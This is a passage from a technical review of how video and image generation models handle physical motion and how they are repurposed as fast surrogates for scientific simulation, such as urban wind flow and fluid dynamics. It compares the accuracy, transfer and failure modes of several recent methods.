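Other errors do not affect the reward. In some of the team's examples, balls change colour after a collision or an extra ball appears. The centre of an outline also carries no information about rotation, so a ball that slides without turning earns the same reward as one that rolls correctly.

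PISA's second training stage shows the same pattern with other rewards. Li and colleagues rewarded overlap between outlines, or agreement in apparent motion or depth. On simulated objects the model had not seen, the motion reward lowered the path error from 0.028 to 0.022 but also reduced the overlap from 0.129 to 0.071. The outline reward raised the overlap to 0.145 but made the path slightly worse. Each reward mainly improved what it measured. FluidGen's reward for turbulent-looking flows had a similar weakness.

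A convincing test of a reward-trained model would therefore measure a quantity that the reward leaves out, such as rotation rate or momentum. The best hint of wider learning in *PhysRVG* is a qualitative example. The pendulum recordings show clock pendulums and single swinging balls, but the trained model could also continue a video of a playground swing.

### A simulator that steers the generator

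Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *MotionCore*, leave the video model unchanged and put the dynamics in a separate component. An AI agent based on GPT-6 Astra first turns the opening picture and the prompt into a three-dimensional scene, with estimates of each object's position, shape and material. A simulator then updates each object's position p and velocity v in steps of Δt = 1/60 second:

p′ = p + Δt·v + ½Δt²·g + learned correction

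v′ = v + Δt·g + learned correction

When objects touch, small networks adjust friction and bounciness within fixed limits, and standard formulas give the new velocities. Software renders the result as a depth video, which guides the frozen generator as it adds colour, texture and light.

MotionCore raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan from 20.05 to 30.27 on 81 rigid-body clips from Physics-IQ Verified, and that of the much larger MiniMax H3 from 39.36 to 44.62. On RigidBench, the 2D path error fell from 0.180 to 0.152 for the small model. The 3D trajectory error did not improve for either model (2.71 to 2.77 for Wan and 2.00 to 2.01 for MiniMax H3), which is surprising because MotionCore supplies depth explicitly. The evaluator's unreliable depth estimates could be hiding a gain, or the agent's estimate of the scene's size could be wrong.

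The name "learned dynamics" can also mislead, because gravity is in the equations before training starts, as constant acceleration was in Latent Dynamics Reasoning. When Wang and colleagues removed the learned corrections, the average position error over a third of a second rose only from 0.518 to 0.520 of an object's radius. The learned version had trained for just 50 steps, so the test doesn't measure what full training adds. On this evidence, MotionCore's gains may come mostly from the hand-written physics.

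### Forecasts inside the generator

*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), by researchers at Yonsei University and Microsoft Research Asia, describes a component that sits within the diffusion transformer. A frozen V-JEPA 2.1, a newer relative of the V-JEPA 2 encoder, processes the opening frame and predicts features for seven later moments. These features enter the transformer as extra slots, the Physical Registry, and the network processes them together with the noisy video. During training, an additional loss rewards similarity between the slots and V-JEPA's features of the real continuation:

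loss = flow-matching loss − 0.5 · (average cosine similarity)

The team fine-tuned four generators on 212,100 clips of web video, physical events, simulations and robots, with no Physics-IQ footage. The table gives the generators' Physics-IQ Verified scores when they are given a single opening frame.

| Model | Original | With Physical Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 30.18 | 36.01 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, expanded prompts | 37.3 | 43.56 |
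| Wan 2.2 14B | 32.2 | 38.44 |
| Cosmos 2.5 2B | 30.65 | 33.71 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | 27.7 | 29.24 |

Expanding the prompts alone raised Cosmos 3 Nano's score by about 7 points, slightly more than the registry did. To separate the effect of the registry from that of the extra data, the researchers fine-tuned Wan 5B on the same clips without the registry, and its score rose by only 0.15 points. This is a good control, though it was run on the model with the smallest gain.

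Another control replaced the forecast with zeros. This cut Cosmos 3 Nano's score to 16.78, far below the original model's, so that network relied heavily on the slots. Wan 14B still scored 35.88 and kept more than half of its gain, so much of its improvement must come from something other than the content of the forecast.

The paper's largest gains are the least informative about physics. In one experiment, the researchers trained Cosmos 2.5 on the centre camera's view of all 66 Physics-IQ experiments and tested it on the left and right views. The registry version scored 51.2, but ordinary fine-tuning also scored 41.3, more than 10 points above the original model. Because the training and test videos show the same events from different angles, a model can score well by remembering what happened.

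The clearest evidence that the registry affects motion comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the forecast with V-JEPA features from another video and kept the opening frame, prompt and noise the same. The generated motion shifted towards that of the other video. But the slots hold V-JEPA's features, not velocities or masses, so their forecast can't follow physical laws any better than V-JEPA's own predictions do.

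### In the model or beside it?

| Approach | Extra training data | Transfer shown | Source of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity adapter | 100 simulated falls | Two-ball drops, a modest gain on real drops | The video model |
| PISA | 5,000 simulated drops | Real drops, but worse at new heights and distances | The video model |
| RigidBench fine-tuning | 5,000 simulated clips | New scenes and objects in the same five tasks | The video model |
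| PhysRVG | About 10 million clips, then 650 marked recordings | A few examples, such as a swing | The video model |
| MotionCore | About 6,000 simulated sequences and 1,200 simulated scenes of spheres | Two generators, neither of them retrained | Equations and learned corrections outside the generator |
| Physical Registry | 212,100 clips | Four generators, each retrained | V-JEPA's forecast and the retrained generator |

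Fine-tuning evidently does more than correct single scenes. The gains extend to new backgrounds, new objects, real footage and a second ball, which memorising the training clips would not easily explain. But none of the four approaches that keep the dynamics in the video model has been shown to learn a law that holds well outside its training conditions, and PISA's results at new heights are evidence against one. The gravity adapter was trained on only a few clips, which suggests that Wan had already learned something useful about falling, perhaps no more than the general shape of an accelerating path, with the wrong speed.

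A thrown ball would be an easy test of whether fine-tuning teaches a law. It accelerates downward at the same rate as a dropped ball, so an adapter that had learned gravity from vertical falls should also correct the vertical motion of a throw. Thozhiyoor and colleagues have not yet tested projectiles.

In MotionCore, a user can simulate a fall on the Moon by changing only the value of g, provided that the generator follows the resulting depth video. The simulator fails when its reconstruction of the scene is wrong or when its equations don't cover the event, such as a splash. A fine-tuned generator can attempt any scene, but a user can't set its gravity directly, because what it learned about gravity is spread across its weights. Its training clips also showed only one value of g.

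## Why does causal fidelity matter for scientific simulation?

An animator rarely needs the correct strength of gravity, but an engineer who wants to know whether a parcel will survive a fall does. In videos generated by Wan 5B, balls fell with an average acceleration of 1.81 m/s². At that rate, a parcel dropped from 2 metres would land at 2.7 m/s. A real one lands at 6.3 m/s, with 5.4 times the energy. An error in the parcel's colour would not affect the engineer's answer.

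Errors in motion can also grow when someone uses them in a calculation. The drag of the wind on a wall is F = ½ρCAv², where ρ is the density of the air, A the area of the wall, C a number that depends on its shape and v the wind speed. If a model's wind speed is 10% too high, the calculated force is 21% too high, since 1.1² = 1.21. If the speed is 10% too low, the force is 19% too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. The power of a wind turbine grows with v³, so a speed 10% too high makes the calculated power 33% too high.

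Scientists and engineers therefore ask for several things that a viewer can do without:

- They need values in physical units. A viewer sees that the wind is stronger in an alley, but an architect has to know whether it exceeds 15 m/s.
- The result has to respond correctly to changed parameters, since people usually run a simulation to find out what would happen if something were different.
- Conserved quantities have to stay constant. If a model loses 0.1% of the water at every step, nobody will notice in a short clip, but 63% is gone after 1,000 steps.
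- Long runs have to stay stable, although the model works from its own earlier output.
- The size of the error has to be known. A designer can allow for an error of 5%, but not for one of unknown size.

Numerical solvers meet these demands fairly well, but they are slow, so researchers train surrogates, which are learned models that replace the simulation. Several teams have recently built surrogates from video generators.

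### From a video model to a wind model

In *Pretrained Video Models as Differentiable Physics Simulators for Urban Wind Flows*, Perini, Bischof and colleagues (2026) turned the 2-billion-parameter LTX-Video into WinDiNet, a surrogate model that predicts the wind between buildings. They simulated 13,000 cases, using 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Each case shows randomly placed blocks from above, in a square 900 to 1,400 metres wide, with wind entering from the left at 0.1 to 20 m/s. The solver computes 112 seconds of two-dimensional flow and stores one frame per second.

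The team stored the horizontal component of the wind velocity in each video pixel's red value, the vertical component in green, and a map of the buildings in blue. It divided all velocities by the same maximum speed, so a user can convert colours back to metres per second. An extra opening frame shows the buildings and the undisturbed wind.

The VAE caused more trouble, because it had learned to compress natural footage. The team measured errors as VRMSE, the root mean squared error divided by the spread of the true field. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a model that predicts the average everywhere. Passing correct wind fields through the original VAE already gave an error of 0.188. Perini and colleagues fine-tuned only the decoder, because the diffusion transformer had learned to work with the encoder's latents. They added penalties for wind that blows through walls and for velocity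 fields with non-zero divergence. The two-dimensional divergence should be zero here, unlike in the magnetic-field images, because the simulated air moves only in the plane. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.070.

Some results show how much of the original video model's behaviour remained. In the unmodified VAE, moving the building map to the green channel raised the error by about 35%, although the choice of colour has no physical meaning. Strengthening the prompt's influence during sampling, a standard technique, made vortices look sharper but not more accurate. Replacing the text prompt with numeric inputs for wind speed and domain size lowered the full model's error from 0.702 to 0.616.

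| Model | VRMSE | Mean error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| WinDiNet | 0.520 | 1.01 |
| RNO | 0.563 | 1.19 |
| OFormer | 0.585 | 1.36 |
| FNO | 0.610 | 1.42 |
| Poseidon | 0.781 | 2.17 |

The other models in the table are neural operators built for physical simulation. WinDiNet beat all of them, but its lead over RNO, which has only 1.2 million parameters, is small. None of these errors is small. Where the true wind speed is 10 m/s, an error of 1 m/s is 10%, which changes the force by about a fifth.

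WinDiNet's main attraction is its speed. It generates all 112 frames in 0.32 seconds, about a thousand times faster than the solver, so the solver must take around five minutes.

Outside the training range, the error rose gradually, from 0.57 at a wind speed of 21 m/s to 0.71 at 27 m/s. This test involves less extrapolation than the wind speeds suggest, because the solver's equations contain no viscosity. Doubling the incoming wind therefore doubles every speed and makes the same pattern unfold twice as fast. Apart from numerical error, wind at 24 m/s across 1,100 metres gives the same pattern as wind at 19.6 m/s across 900 metres, which lies within the training range. A user can also avoid extrapolating by running the surrogate at a speed within that range and rescaling the result.

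The test on building layouts from Barcelona, Berlin, Paris and Zürich is more informative. WinDiNet's error was 0.683, compared with 0.803 for RNO, the next best. But rules for pedestrian comfort depend on how often the wind exceeds a threshold, and two of the neural operators predicted the distribution of wind speeds slightly better than WinDiNet did.

In runs four times as long as the training clips, the error stopped growing after a while because the model had drifted towards an averaged wind, without the gusts that make a street dangerous.

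### An optimiser looks for mistakes

WinDiNet is differentiable with respect to its inputs, including the positions of buildings. Perini and colleagues used this to rearrange a district of 52 buildings, 15 of which could move. They penalised the shares of wind speeds in a target area that were above 15 m/s, above 5 m/s and below 1 m/s, giving the first ten times the weight of the others, and reduced this penalty with 200 steps of gradient descent on the building positions. They then ran the solver on the resulting layout, and repeated the experiment with OFormer as the surrogate.

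| Share of wind speeds, according to the solver | Original layout | Optimised with WinDiNet | Optimised with OFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 15 m/s | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Above 5 m/s | 49.7% | 12.8% | 36.6% |
| Below 1 m/s | 6.8% | 23.7% | 11.4% |

The new layouts are real improvements, although WinDiNet's leaves almost a quarter of the wind speeds in the target area close to zero. The sum of the three penalties fell by about 53% with WinDiNet and 37% with OFormer. OFormer's error on the ordinary test was only about an eighth higher than WinDiNet's, so a modest difference in accuracy led to a large difference in the designs. In the later steps, OFormer kept predicting improvements while the solver's penalty levelled off or rose. WinDiNet also predicted a slightly better result than the solver did throughout.

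Errors in the optimiser's favour are to be expected. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, write out why. Let F(a) be the true result of a design a, F̂(a) the surrogate's prediction, u* the desired result and Δ(a) = F(a) − F̂(a) the surrogate's error. Then

‖F(a) − u*‖² = ‖F̂(a) − u*‖² + 2⟨F̂(a) − u*, Δ(a)⟩ + ‖Δ(a)‖²

The optimiser evaluates only the first term on the right. It can make that term tiny by moving to a design where Δ is large, and Δ tends to be large for designs unlike those in training.

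Even an unbiased surrogate produces this effect. Suppose 1,000 layouts all have a true peak wind of 10 m/s, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The lowest predicted peak will be about 6.8 m/s. An engineer who trusted that figure would underestimate the drag by a factor of about 2.2, although the surrogate's typical error is 10%.

Yang and colleagues tested the problem on fluid seeping through porous material, where the task was to find a permeability that produces a given pressure. Plain gradient descent through the surrogate, from a random start, ended with a relative pressure error of 0.876. When a second network kept the search close to realistic materials, the error was 0.023. For a simpler kind of material, whose permeability takes only two values, the error was 0.052 without the second network and 0.011 with it, so the harm from searching without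 that network depends heavily on the problem.

Retraining the surrogate during the search also helps, but does not remove the difficulty. *Learning While Searching* (2026) compared the direction given by a retrained surrogate with the true one on two test problems. Following the surrogate's direction would have reduced the true error in 92% of the checks on one problem and 79% on the other.

### Changing the conditions during a run

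A surrogate can be accurate on every test with fixed conditions and still respond wrongly when those conditions change. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *PhysDial*. They adapted the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 to eight families of two-dimensional simulations, including turbulence, chemical reactions and sound waves. The network receives numbers such as viscosity together with the noise level, force patterns as reference frames, and a sentence naming the equation as the prompt. It takes two frames, generates four, and then continues from the last two it generated.

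The main test resembles the one in which the earthquake stopped halfway. From the same state, the solver computes one future under the old condition, uᴬ, and one under the new condition, uᴮ. The response of a prediction û is

r = ⟨û − uᴬ, uᴮ − uᴬ⟩ / ‖uᴮ − uᴬ‖²

If a velocity would be 2 m/s under the old condition and 3 m/s under the new one, a prediction of 2.4 m/s has r = 0.4. A model that ignores the change has r = 0, and one that follows it fully has r = 1. For a whole field, a correct prediction must have r = 1, but a prediction with r = 1 can still have errors unrelated to the change.

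Dai and colleagues ran this test on Kolmogorov flow, a fluid driven by a wave-shaped force. After the model trained only on runs with fixed conditions, its response was 0.70 when the spacing of the waves changed and about 0.4 when their strength changed. The likely reason is that the model hardly needed its numeric inputs, since a linear probe could read the viscosity and wave spacing almost perfectly from two past frames. In the earthquake experiment, Wan likewise ignored the lamp's numeric length.

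To fix this, the team added runs in which a condition changes partway, about 5% of all training samples, and gave a control model the same amount of extra training on fixed conditions. The response rose to 0.88 for the spacing and about 0.75 for the strength, and the error after the change halved. This is good evidence that the new data caused the improvement, not the longer training. However, when viscosity dropped far below the training range, the new model's error was more than a third higher than the control's.

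In another experiment, a strength was fixed at 1 in every training run. At a strength of 0.5, the model's error was 2.7 times that of a model trained on that value. A few extra runs at 0.7 and 1.4 reduced the factor to about 1.3.

The same switched runs hardly helped Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that was pretrained on physical simulations and infers the physics from past frames. Dai and colleagues added a condition input to Walrus and fine-tuned it on the same data, but its response stayed at 0.12 or below. A much smaller convolutional network, a U-Net, did respond when it received the conditions from the start.

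With fixed conditions, the results are mixed. On datasets from The Well, a public collection of simulations, the U-Net had the lowest error on five of six tests with familiar conditions. PhysDial had the lowest on seven of ten tests with new ones. On longer runs of Kolmogorov flow, PhysDial had 1.07 times the correct energy in the small eddies, while Walrus had 7.1 times the correct energy.

### Pictures as numbers

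Mizrahi (2026), in *Image Editing Models are Numerical Simulators*, fine-tuned an image editor, FLUX.2-klein, rather than a video model, on ten kinds of problem. For heat spreading along a rod, the picture has position on one axis and time on the other, so the model draws the whole history at once. Other tasks include air flow around a body, cracks, and stress around a hole in a plate. Each task has its own LoRA, trained on solutions from an established solver. The paper shows randomly chosen test cases next to the solver's solutions, but it does not compare the model with other surrogates or test it outside the training range. Mizrahi presents the results as a demonstration of what the editor can represent.

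The pictures look right, but they are hard to convert into physical values. In the stress task, brightness stops increasing at each picture's 99th percentile, so the highest 1% of stresses look the same. These stresses are mostly at the edge of the hole, where an engineer would expect a crack to start. In the heat task, the colour scale depends on the largest value in the heating or in the solution, so a user without the solution may not be able to convert the colours to degrees. Mizrahi suggests giving the model the scale as an extra input. Conservation is also hard to enforce, because the model works on latents, where nobody can directly add up mass or energy.

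The method failed on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in which small differences grow exponentially. Passing the starting picture through the VAE changed it by up to about 2%, too little for a viewer to see. When Mizrahi gave the altered picture to the exact solver, the error reached 10% by time 5.9. Extensive fine-tuning of the VAE only delayed this to about time 20.

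*VideoPDE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does not use a VAE. Its diffusion transformer works directly on the simulated values and learns only from simulations. It treats every problem as filling in missing parts of a clip. It can predict the future from the first frame, reconstruct the past from the last frame, or use readings from a few sensors to fill in everything between them.

For three systems, Li and colleagues compared the model with three neural operators and an earlier diffusion method on 100 unseen runs each. Forecasting from a complete first frame gave these errors:

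| System | VideoPDE | Best of the four baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Waves in layered material | 1.21% | 6.7% |
| Decaying fluid flow | 0.45% | 2.71% |
| Kolmogorov flow | 2.95% | 7.4% |

With sensors at 1% of the points, the error for the decaying flow was 0.80%. The error was higher for reconstructing that flow's past, at 9.87% compared with 6.9% for the best neural operator. Viscosity erases small eddies, so many different pasts lead to the same final frame and there may be no single correct answer.

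Results from an early version of VideoPDE support Mizrahi's diagnosis. The error was 1.46% when the network worked on the values themselves and 7.13% when it worked on latents, even though the VAE had been trained for the task. The main tests use the same equations and constants as training, so they show accurate interpolation but give little evidence of how the model would handle a changed viscosity.

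### Video diffusion as a correction

In *Bridging Sequential Deep Operator Network and Video Diffusion*, Park, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined two networks. A neural operator first predicts the whole solution, which tends to be right in outline but blurred. A video diffusion model then learns only the difference between that prediction and the true solution. They tested this on 4,800 simulations of fluid in a box whose lid slides at a changing speed, and on 9,314 simulations of a metal specimen stretched beyond its elastic limit.

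| Method | Error, fluid in a box | Error, stretched metal |
|---|---|---|
| Neural operator alone | 4.58% | 1.67 MPa |
| Video diffusion alone | 8.24% | 46.7 MPa |
| Diffusion predicts the full solution, given the operator's | 1.11% | 1.33 MPa |
| Diffusion predicts only the correction | 0.83% | 1.20 MPa |

Video diffusion alone did badly, even though it received the full history of the lid or the load. It was almost useless on the metal task, and on the fluid task its error was largest in the later frames. The neural operator apparently supplied most of the response to the cause, and the diffusion model supplied the detail. Some failures also don't show up in the average error. For the metal, the combined method's worst relative error was still 15.3%, compared with 18.1% for the operator alone.

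The team split the simulations at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so every test has a new lid motion or load, but of a kind seen in training. The tests don't show whether the correction would still help with a thicker fluid or a stronger load, or would add convincing detail to a wrong outline.

### Does ordinary video help?

| System | Pretrained on ordinary images or video | Against purpose-built surrogates | Test outside the training range |
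|---|---|---|---|
| WinDiNet | Yes | 8% lower error than the best of six | Faster wind, other domain sizes, real cities |
| PhysDial | Yes | Behind the U-Net on most familiar cases from The Well, ahead on most new ones | New constants and forces, changes during a run |
| Image editor | Yes | No comparison | None |
| VideoPDE | No | 60% to 83% lower forecast error | None in the main tests |
| Operator plus diffusion | No | 82% lower error for the fluid, 28% for the metal | None |

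Two of the teams tested what pretraining contributes by removing it. When Perini and colleagues trained WinDiNet's transformer from random weights with the same computing budget, the error rose from 0.52 to 0.57, about the level of RNO. Training the VAE from scratch as well raised it to 0.92. In PhysDial, starting from random weights multiplied the error by 1.15 and weakened the response to every change of force. So pretraining helps, but longer training might close part of the gap.

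It is less clear whether the transferred knowledge is physics. Ordinary footage contains no red-and-green maps of wind velocity, and the network may mainly inherit a general ability to track shapes through space and time. With the same computing budget, PhysDial's error was 1.66 to 1.85 times as high when it was built on the 14-billion-parameter Wan as when it was built on the small one. This suggests that larger video models don't carry more usable physics, although a larger network probably also needs more training.

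Nguyen, Koneru and Grover (2025), in *PhysiX*, are more confident that knowledge from natural video carries over. They trained a 4.5-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Cosmos on eight datasets from The Well. The resulting model predicted the next frame better than four standard networks on five of the eight, and it stayed accurate far longer for flows such as sliding layers of fluid. For steady sound-like waves in a staircase-shaped space, however, a neural operator's error was about 39 times smaller. The model was also much larger than the networks it was compared with, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

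Purpose-built models also become less accurate over long runs. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Park, Koric and colleagues, 2026) tested six trained models on six datasets. In 140 of 144 cases, the error over the whole run was larger than the error over the first frames, typically by a factor of two. The models beat a simple average of the field in 104 cases over the first frames, but in only 53 over the whole run.

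### When an imperfect generator is good enough

Screening is the clearest case. If a surrogate takes 0.32 seconds per layout and a solver takes five minutes, an architect can rank 1,000 layouts in about five minutes and check the best ten with the solver in under an hour. Running the solver on all 1,000 would take more than three days. The surrogate only has to rank good designs near the top, because the solver corrects any overly optimistic estimates among the ten it checks.

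Two design studies use surrogates to develop designs and a simulator to check them. In *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems* (2026), a surrogate helped shape lenses that a full solver then checked. Optimising with the surrogate was 5.14 times as fast as with the solver in one case and 1.29 times as fast in the other. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes a loop that trains surrogates, uses them to find promising designs, checks selected designs with a trusted simulator, and repeats.

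Any estimate of the solver time WinDiNet saves should also include the 13,000 runs used to make its training data. An architect optimising 15 buildings with the wind solver alone, by changing each coordinate slightly in turn, would need about 31 runs per step, or 6,200 runs for 200 steps. By this rough count, the surrogate starts to save solver time only with the third such project.

Visualisation requires even less of a generator. If a solver has already calculated where smoke goes, a video model can add light and texture, as MotionCore's generator does for rigid bodies, and nobody has to measure anything in the finished clip. This becomes dangerous if someone later treats the clip as data.

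Screening requires the surrogate to respond to whatever the designer is changing. The unmodified generators in *PhysWeep* produced falls with no detectable connection to the gravity in the prompt. If an engineer used one of them to compare landing gear for the Moon and for Mars, the ranking would depend on the random seed, and checking the top ten designs with a solver would be no better than checking ten at random.
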